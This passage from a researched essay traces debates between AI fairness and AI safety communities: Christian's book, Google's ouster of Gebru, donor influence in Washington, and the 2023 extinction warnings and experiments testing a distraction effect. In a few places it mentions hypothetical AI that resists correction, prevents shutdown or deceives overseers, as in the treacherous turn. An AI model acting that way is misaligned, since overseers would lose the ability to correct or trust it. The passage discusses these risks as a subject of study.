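The strongest part of Christian's case is that both kinds of failure involve a proxy, so someone who had studied the bicycle program would know to look for the same kind of mistake in the courts' software. The Danish researchers wanted a program that could reach a destination, but they rewarded progress toward it. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data behind their software records arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. In a passage reproduced in SuperSummary's study guide to *The Alignment Problem*, Christian notes that a criminal who evades arrest enters the records as low-risk, and that police who use such predictions to plan their patrols can make new arrests that seem to confirm the predictions.

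The comparison fails on the question of whose objective the machine got wrong. The Danish researchers all wanted the same thing, but the manufacturer, county, judges and defendants involved with COMPAS did not. A machine that perfectly learned the preferences of a prejudiced lender would be aligned with the lender and would still discriminate. Christian sees part of this problem, and compares future digital assistants to "butlers who are paid on commission", because they will also serve the companies that make them.

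Russell's principles don't settle it either, because they refer to human preferences as if people agreed. He discusses the case of several people, but as Shah observed, it is much less developed than that of one person and one robot. If Harriet is late for a meeting with Ivan, a robot that served only her might make him even later so that she doesn't have to apologise. A robot that gave equal weight to everyone's preferences would leave for Somalia, where people need more help, so nobody would buy it. Questions of fairness fall almost entirely within this unfinished part of the theory.

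Calling an injustice a misspecified objective also suggests that a better specification exists. Chouldechova had proved that a risk score like COMPAS usually can't satisfy both definitions of fairness. Christian tells that story well and doesn't pretend that engineers can resolve the conflict. But somebody still has to decide which defendants should bear the errors, and voters and the defendants themselves have a claim to make that decision. They might also decide that the county shouldn't buy a score at all, which is hard to express as a change to the score's objective.

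Using one word for both problems also obscures a difference that matters to people who fear catastrophe. COMPAS never resisted correction. Broward County could have stopped using it at any time, but its officials chose to continue. Russell and Bostrom fear a machine that prevents people from making that choice, and a county could fix all its software without learning much about how to stop such a machine.

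Whether this weakness is fatal depends on how AI develops. Christian told Wiblin that he expected AI to develop gradually from existing machine learning, and that researchers seemed able to align the systems of the day. On that view, working on today's failures prepares researchers for later ones. Researchers at MIRI expected abilities to jump, and thought the methods in use could not be made safe for much more powerful systems. If they are right, success with bail scores and chatbots could mislead people, as safe driverless cars do in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn. Christian thought they were probably wrong but wanted more people working on their view, given the stakes.

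So grouping fairness and loss of control under one word works better as a diagnosis than as a research programme. It identifies a real cause of both kinds of harm, which is a good reason for the two communities to read each other's papers. But each problem also needs its own remedy, since bail scores require a political decision and a superintelligence would require a working off switch.

### One book, several subjects

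Readers disagreed about which field Christian's book described. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) called it a chronicle of "the field of technical AI safety" and named sixteen researchers at the centre whose work it covers. Cathy O'Neil wrote that the book "masterfully surveys the 'AI fairness' community", in praise quoted on the web page for Christian (2020), *The Alignment Problem*. The following June, Stanford HAI's *Reboot* (2021) advertised a talk by Christian about his "accessible, engaging history of AI ethics".

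Each of these descriptions fits part of the book, and their writers had their own reasons for choosing that part. CHAI was advertising its researchers, and a publisher quotes O'Neil because she is famous for writing about unfair algorithms. *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, instead treated the book as a warning about autonomous weapons. Virginia Dignum discussed it in *Nature* alongside *Atlas of AI* by Kate Crawford, who five years earlier had called fears of superintelligence a distraction.

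Approval from both communities therefore doesn't show that either accepted the merger, since O'Neil could recommend the book for its chapters on fairness and Wiblin for the rest. It is also hard to find out what the sceptics thought, because Christian didn't name the interviewees who disagreed with him. He said some had told him off the record that the research would come to nothing, and that a few of them later changed their minds.

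### The word "alignment"

The term in Christian's title was fairly new. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares trace "AI alignment problem" to "Corrigibility", a 2014 paper they wrote with Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about machines that don't resist correction. They had previously called it the "friendly AI" problem, while others, including Bostrom, called it the control problem. Russell was writing about machines aligned with human values in the same year. All of them had in mind machines far more capable than any that existed.

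"Alignment" was easier to apply broadly than the older terms. "Control" suggests a machine that might escape, but almost anything can be out of line with what people want. Christian defines the problem as how to ensure that models "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend", and do what we want, and he applies this to machine learning in general. A blurb for his book, reproduced by The Human Journey, explicitly adds fairness, with the words "And fairly?" after the question of how to make algorithms do what we want.

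Chatbots then widened the everyday use of the word. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a language model that it described as better aligned with its users. OpenAI paid people to rank the model's answers, trained a reward model to predict their rankings, and then trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The same procedure could train a chatbot to follow instructions, admit ignorance or avoid racial slurs. Companies now had one department and one word for jobs that the two communities had considered separately. They probably would have done so without a book's influence, since OpenAI's researchers were already training language models on human preferences in 2019, before Christian's book came out.

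Some people who worried about extinction disliked the result. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method, warned in December 2022 that the public might come to associate alignment with timid, inoffensive chatbots and turn against it. Yudkowsky and others adopted a deliberately clumsy replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which companies were unlikely to use in their marketing. In Gieryn's terms, they were trying to win back territory, because the new word excludes discrimination and nearly everything else that chatbot companies call alignment. It caught on mainly among people who already agreed with them. "Alignment" kept its wider meaning, and both research literatures still address value alignment.

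### Evidence of influence

The best testimony for *Human Compatible* comes from Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Pearl wrote in an endorsement that the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about control. Endorsements are meant to sell books, but few eminent scientists use one to say they have changed their minds. A newcomer who was learning about alignment from the book wrote the post *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* Neither the endorsement nor the post shows that the book changed anyone's research. The main technical papers behind Russell's proposal appeared about three years before the book, which explained an existing programme to a larger audience.

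The timing is even less favourable for *The Alignment Problem*. Christian recalled that researchers at the main machine-learning conference in 2016 got puzzled looks when they said they worked on safety, and that by 2017 the conference had a full-day workshop on the subject. He delivered his manuscript in October 2019, so the book can't have caused that growth. He also told Wiblin in 2021 that people from technical safety and the fairness workshops were writing more papers together. He was well placed to notice, but he gave no figures, and he had spent four years on a book that said the two groups should collaborate.

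There is little evidence from after publication of the book's influence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, listed it among five books that had inspired him in 2021, but didn't tie any decision to it. A spring 2024 essay on the book on Hofstra University's website (2025) suggests that at least one teacher assigned it, but is little evidence of how widely universities taught it. Even a large number of citations would be weak evidence, because a survey for general readers is the kind of book that researchers cite in an introduction and don't otherwise use. Christian hoped that the book would reach students who were deciding what to do with their lives, but finding out whether it did would require asking them.

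Christian's own change of career is the clearest one connected with *The Alignment Problem*. He had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley since 2012 and was affiliated with CHAI when the book came out, so he was never quite an outsider. In 2023 he won a scholarship for a doctorate at Oxford, and he completed it with a 2026 thesis on models of preference and reward in minds and machines. In 2025 he and four colleagues presented a study of ten reward models at FAccT, the fairness conference. They used the models to score every possible one-token answer (a word or part of a word) to questions about values, and found that models built for similar purposes often disagreed. Some were also biased against particular identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training meant to make chatbots harmless.

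## Reporting on Google's ethics team and on who pays for AI safety, 2020 to 2024

About two months after *The Alignment Problem* presented fairness and technical safety as one project, Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a research paper. Over the next three years, reporters wrote less about what AI researchers studied and more about who paid them. Most of that coverage made it harder for fairness and safety researchers to cooperate.

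Journalism helped lead Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, to study bias in AI. According to Simonite's Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), ProPublica's story on COMPAS made her wonder whether the crime data in her own doctoral research reflected biased policing. The next year she took a job studying such problems. Her impatience with fears of superintelligence dates from the same period. After the main machine-learning conference of 2016, where she had counted six other Black people among 8,500 attendees, she wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and that she was worried instead about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers.

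### What the paper argued

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, which learn to predict text by processing enormous amounts of it. That month Gebru, whose team had not been invited, contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began a paper with a graduate student and several of Gebru's colleagues.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed known problems, starting with energy, and reported no new experiments. One earlier study had estimated that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than fifty times an average person's annual emissions. That figure came from an unusually large search for the best model design. Training Google's BERT model a single time produced about 1/435 as much, according to estimates in MIT Technology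 Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

The argument about data is stronger. Text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and the datasets had become too large for anyone to check. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also made a distraction argument, but about language research rather than AI safety. It argued that models were passing tests of understanding by exploiting superficial cues, and that the effort spent on them left less for methods that might capture meaning. The title comes from its claim that a language model stitches words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot, while readers supply the meaning. That claim has proved a poor guide to what later models could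 do, but the paper's concerns about energy and undocumented data don't depend on it.

### Fired or resigned

The two sides agree on much of what happened next. In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more open. If Google refused, she would leave once her team was settled. She also wrote to an internal list for women, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. Kacholia replied that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed, and cited the email to the list.

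Gebru said Google had fired her, and blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said she had resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed her email and his in full. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias.

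The complaint about missing references doesn't explain much. The draft had 128 references, and researchers normally fix such gaps by revising. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The fairness conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean may be right about the notice, but he had known about the project since October and had told Gebru he would learn from reading the paper.

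None of this establishes a motive, and Simonite could not determine who had decided to stop the paper. Some people thought Google was protecting a profitable technology. Others suspected that rival "responsible AI" teams, which worked more closely with product managers, thought Gebru's group was intruding on their work. If the latter were right, the dispute began as boundary-work inside one company.

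News outlets emphasised different aspects of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) put diversity in the headline. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from Bender and stressed that language models were key to Google's business. CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) stated in its headline that Google had fired her, which Google denied. By the end of December, Wired's commentary *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) had broadened the story to an entire field that large companies control and fund.

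That last version matched what researchers did next. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. Google said she had taken confidential documents out of the company, but her lawyers said she was fired for raising concerns about race and gender. Reporters spread the news but probably didn't cause the reaction, since Gebru had announced her own departure on Twitter and thousands of people signed a protest letter within days.

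AI safety had almost no part in the dispute, which might even have given the ethics and safety communities a common grievance. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher known for work on attacks against machine learning, complained internally that company lawyers had weakened another paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology.

### An institute outside the companies

On 2 December 2021, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) presents it as a response to the need for research free from the influence of large technology companies. Gebru gave the dispute at Google as her reason for founding it and chose the first anniversary of her departure for the launch. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), DAIR started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society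 foundations and the Kapor Center. Press coverage had made Gebru famous, which may have helped her win foundation funding, though none of the foundations cited it.

DAIR gave AI ethics a base independent of Google. It also gave Gebru a position from which to criticise AI safety's donors, who were funding some of the laboratories building large language models.

### Gebru's essay on effective altruism

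Wired published Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt that month, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Gebru argued that the movement was driving AI research and had helped start a race to build harmful systems.

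Much of her evidence was about money. Former OpenAI executives had founded Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, by her account mostly from billionaires in the movement. FTX's charitable fund was sponsoring a safety workshop at the main machine-learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed technical AI safety and AI governance as its top two recommendations.

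She inferred from this that "research priorities follow the funding". The most persuasive part of her argument is that people who feared advanced AI had paid companies to build it. OpenAI's founders had cited the danger, and the company went on to build GPT-3, the model that set off the race she describes.

But Gebru's essay gives less evidence about what kept the race going. She notes that OpenAI stopped restricting the sharing of realistic generated faces after Stability AI, a new competitor, called such measures "paternalistic". That looks like ordinary commercial pressure. Google had also put BERT into its search engine for business reasons.

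Someone copied the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew few replies. One reader proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement, and another thought this would waste everyone's time. A third rejected the idea that financial interests had captured effective altruism, but suggested that the best way to refute Gebru was to work on the harms she had listed.

### Student groups and their backers

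In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post* reported on AI safety clubs at universities, in an article the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Clubs had started on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's new fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year. It also offered $14,500 towards health insurance and could cover as much as $100,000 of a group's expenses. Open Philanthropy had also given two Stanford professors more than $1.5 million to start an initiative on existential risk.

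Those sums are documented, but the claim that the money produced the students' beliefs is an inference, and the account of Gabriel Mukobi, the student Tiku followed most closely, complicates it. Mukobi told her that he at first found extinction by AI hard to believe. He joined Stanford's effective altruism club because he was interested in animal welfare, and rapid progress in AI during 2022 made the warnings more convincing. The grants may have done more to help students like him act on their worries than to create those worries.

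The plan Mukobi published for his club in 2022 is better evidence of separation. He wrote that the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Paul Edwards, one of the two Stanford professors, complained of an "alternate universe" in which online forums replaced academic review. He also said that faculty interest was growing and that the computer science department would soon teach its own class on alignment.

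The clubs used popular writing to recruit. Reading groups gave students free copies of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, and Mukobi's club gave away *Superintelligence*. In the spring of 2023, Mukobi emailed students a warning in which each word of one sentence linked to a recent article, post or video about the danger. Donor-backed groups were handing out the books, so it makes little sense here to treat books and grants as competing explanations.

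Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that it and the larger risks both came from systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. He said the larger risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others". Levine was defending a grant programme with essentially the same diagnosis that Russell and Christian had given. It has the same gap, because it doesn't cover cases where a lender may discriminate on purpose.

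The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk with Jaan Tallinn, objected to the dismissive tone of such coverage. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks that journalists who call extinction hypothetical are making the managers' mistake, and that both near and distant risks need attention. His argument is a good reply to the claim that the risk is too speculative to study, but it doesn't address whether one donor should pay for so much of the research.

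### Fellows in Washington

The most consequential allegations concerned Congress. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico in October, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

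Bordelon also documented Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its programme officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million in two grants to Georgetown's CSET, which includes robustness in its definition of AI safety. A researcher at the RAND Corporation, another grantee, told associates that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the associates to keep it off the public internet.

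Critics inferred that the network would shift Congress's attention from bias and privacy to licences that protected the leading companies. Deborah Raji, by then a researcher at Berkeley, said licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Their concern was reasonable, since an outside funder with a view on legislation was paying people to help write it. But the article doesn't identify any clause that a fellow inserted or any bill on present harms that a fellow blocked.

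The people named in the story disputed the inference. Levine said Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy sought candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

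The story became harsher as others repeated it. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) told *Fortune*'s readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although Horizon listed its fellows on its website. A follow-up, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that more than half a dozen sceptical researchers thought the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety, but it didn't measure that effect. By contrast, Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* described the same programme, with the same first funder, as a way to help lawmakers keep up with technology.

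### The TESCREAL critique

In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the criticism as an academic paper in the journal *First Monday*. Their term "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to transform humanity through technology or spread it into space. Rationalism here means the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

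According to Longterm Wiki's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the seven ideologies in the acronym share roots in eugenics and present AGI as a route to utopia. Gebru and Torres connect early eugenicists, who hoped to improve the human stock, to transhumanists, who hope to surpass it, and then to the people who founded and funded AGI laboratories. On this account, people who promise that AGI will bring paradise belong to the same tradition as people who warn that it will cause extinction. They recommend giving up on AGI and building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

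Torres explained the acronym at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, saying that the same people kept turning up in several movements and that listing all their connections was unmanageable. Torres's example was Nick Bostrom, who helped found longtermism and whose institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom also drew criticism in January 2023, when a racist email about intelligence that he had written decades earlier came to light. He apologised for its use of a slur but for little else.

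Overlapping memberships are good evidence of a social network, but they don't show that its members share the same beliefs. Globaia, which sets out the seven movements, reproduces one of the paper's quotations, from the team behind the rationalist forum LessWrong, who say their main motive is making powerful AI turn out well. The quotation connects rationalists to AI safety but doesn't connect either to eugenics.

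The label fits AI safety researchers as a group even less well. Many of them, including Thomas Dietterich and Stuart Russell, came from mainstream computer science. Extinction would also be a disaster by almost any moral theory, including one that counts only people alive today. Steve Luby, the epidemiologist who taught Stanford's class on human extinction with Edwards, told Tiku that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Even where the history is right, it can't settle whether the danger is real, and neither can Crawford's remark about affluent white men.

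*Robots are Racist*, a hostile commentary in Pirate Wires, objected that Gebru portrays men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who by then wanted companies to stop, but a poor one of OpenAI's founders, who warned about AGI and then set out to build it. Gebru's critique is most useful as a history of some founders and donors, who can shape a field even if most people working in it don't share their philosophy.

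### What the reporting changed

Congress kept accepting Horizon's fellows. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, under the 1970 law that Politico had described. Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The article repeated Stretton's complaint word for word, but applied it to the fellows' suspected influence on exports of advanced chips to China.

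Horizon doesn't seem to have become much more open about its funding. In 2023, Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of it still came from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, Horizon said only that its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum. Some fellows had meanwhile published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, which suggests that Zwetsloot was right about the range of their views.

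Congress never passed the licensing rules that critics feared. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign, led by IBM and Meta, against strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Politico's stories may have made lawmakers warier of safety advocates, but the companies had plenty of money and their own reasons to oppose regulation.

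Some distancing from effective altruism began before the critical coverage. Mukobi omitted the movement and longtermism from his recruiting email in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed and Gebru's essay appeared. His plan that summer had already mentioned "reputational hazards". The clearest response to a news story was his club's decision to stop giving away *Superintelligence* after Bostrom's old email surfaced. The book had been helping to recruit safety researchers at the university, and it lost some readers there because of the scandal about its author.

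AI ethics groups also organised separately. In September 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and others held a briefing at the Capitol on civil rights and AI, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji told Bordelon that this loose alliance had far less money and coordination than the network around Open Philanthropy.

Some effective altruists still hoped to cooperate. A post on their forum, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, called Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell unfair and urged readers to support them as much as possible. It then quoted a recent tweet in which Gebru dismissed "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

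## The extinction warnings of 2023 and whether they displaced concern about present harms

Critics of AI safety complained about more than money. In the spring of 2023, a series of public warnings about human extinction made headlines, and critics argued that these warnings were drawing attention away from present harms.

### Four warnings in nine weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's grants in 2015, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. In a single paragraph, the signatories raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation. They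 asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research, but did not mention discrimination. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

The letter's opening claim is that "extensive research" shows AI can pose profound risks, and a footnote lists twelve works in support. Four of them are the popular books by Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Christian. The alphabetical list begins with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known AI ethics paper. The letter's drafters therefore treated books for general readers as research and cited them alongside work from AI ethics to support the same claim.

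The paper's authors objected within days. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with the letter's call for watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and named worker exploitation and data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

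"None" is too strong, because the letter asks whether machines should fill information channels with untruth and warns against leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that Gebru and colleagues quoted with approval. But it does not mention the workers who filter the output of language models or the artists whose work companies had taken. Gebru and colleagues also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it gives software a responsibility that belongs to the companies building it. That point holds however capable the software is, but their description of human-competitive intelligence as imaginary has not held up. In Gieryn's terms, the Future of Life Institute had tried to expand its territory to include the work of Gebru and colleagues, and they refused.

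Yudkowsky made the opposite criticism of the letter in an essay that TIME published on 29 March. He had not signed because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Like Bostrom, he thought people would get only one chance, and he guessed that making such a machine safe could take thirty years or more. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and a limit on computing power that would fall over time. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In notes added over the next two days, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. The essay does not discuss discrimination, misinformation or jobs. The omission makes sense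 if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, but the essay gives readers who doubt him no other reason to regulate AI.

The next warning covered a wider range of dangers. It came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, and who left Google so that he could speak freely. Prakash (2023) reported on 1 May, in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, that Hinton feared fake text and pictures would leave the average person unable to "know what is true anymore". He also worried about jobs and about what "bad actors" would do, and thought companies should not scale up the technology until they understood whether they could control it. Two weeks later Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today. Their criticism was reasonable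 for some of what Hinton said, but one of his main concerns, fake pictures, was already a problem.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the day. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which was not part of what people signed, the center called it crucial to deal with the harm AI was already doing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use.

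In June *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price, whose main target was the editorial, replied that its editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

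The editors had some reason to be suspicious of a statement signed by three chief executives. But one of the three, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced AI, which would make little sense as a way to avoid regulation unless he expected to write the rules. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, made the opposite argument that November, warning against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems.

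### What finite attention implies

In 2016, when few politicians were talking about superintelligence, Crawford called fears of it a distraction. That claim mattered more by 2023. The argument is that people and institutions have limited attention, so present harms would have received more of it if extinction had received less. Joy Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones also redirects money and legislators' time.

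Attention is finite, but extinction warnings could draw it from subjects other than present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a week about AI, all about present harms. If the editor keeps to ten and gives four to extinction, present harms lose four stories. But if the warnings lead her to run twenty stories about AI, eight of them about extinction, present harms gain two, and some other subject, perhaps sport, loses space. The disagreement is about what extinction stories replace, and the answer could easily differ for newspaper space, public worry, committee hearings and grants.

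For most of 2023, people on both sides said whether extinction warnings displaced concern about present harms without measuring anything. Safety researchers generally said there was room for both concerns, and Brauner and Chan (2023) argued this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which appeared in the magazine that had printed Yudkowsky's essay. Their message was welcome, but wanting both problems to get attention doesn't show whether they compete for it.

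### Testing the claim on the public

The most careful test so far looked at public worry. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the content rather than a newspaper's tone or politics.

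In the first study, in February, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be. In May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separate questions about how likely each problem was over the next ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. In June, they put all three questions to 4,800 more Americans.

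The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. By the usual standard, chance is unlikely to explain a result with a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
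| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their concern about present harms mostly did not change, and in the first study it rose. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, and expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

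The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which the distraction argument predicts. On its own, this result would easily be significant at the 5% level. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at that level would produce three or four false positives on average even if headlines had no effect. After adjustment for the number of tests, the result just misses the threshold. They asked the same question in the third study and found a small rise. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the data fit any effect from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so a real effect in Britain remains possible.

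Rating risks also doesn't require choosing between them. Someone who has just read about extinction can rate every danger on the list nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation officer with a fixed budget has to leave something out. Either could stop working on biased algorithms while remaining as worried about them as before. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and offered a petition to sign, which is closer to a real choice, but they tested the distraction argument with the ratings.

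The participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from working in an office where colleagues, donors and lobbyists have talked about extinction for months. Even the group that read nothing had lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure and could not show what people would have thought without any. The paper's title claims more than this kind of evidence can support. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones.

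Finding out whether the warnings displaced newspaper coverage of present harms would take a different study, one that counts stories about those harms before and after the warnings and compares the change with the growth in AI coverage as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi cite work by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins on British headlines in 2023 to support their remark that alarming coverage often takes up existential themes, but a description of alarming headlines can't show displacement.

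### Searches, followers and grants

Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance looked at data from outside the laboratory for signs that the extinction warnings had displaced concern about present harms. He disclosed that his work was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, which gave him some reason to prefer the answer he reached. He used five kinds of evidence and called each weak on its own.

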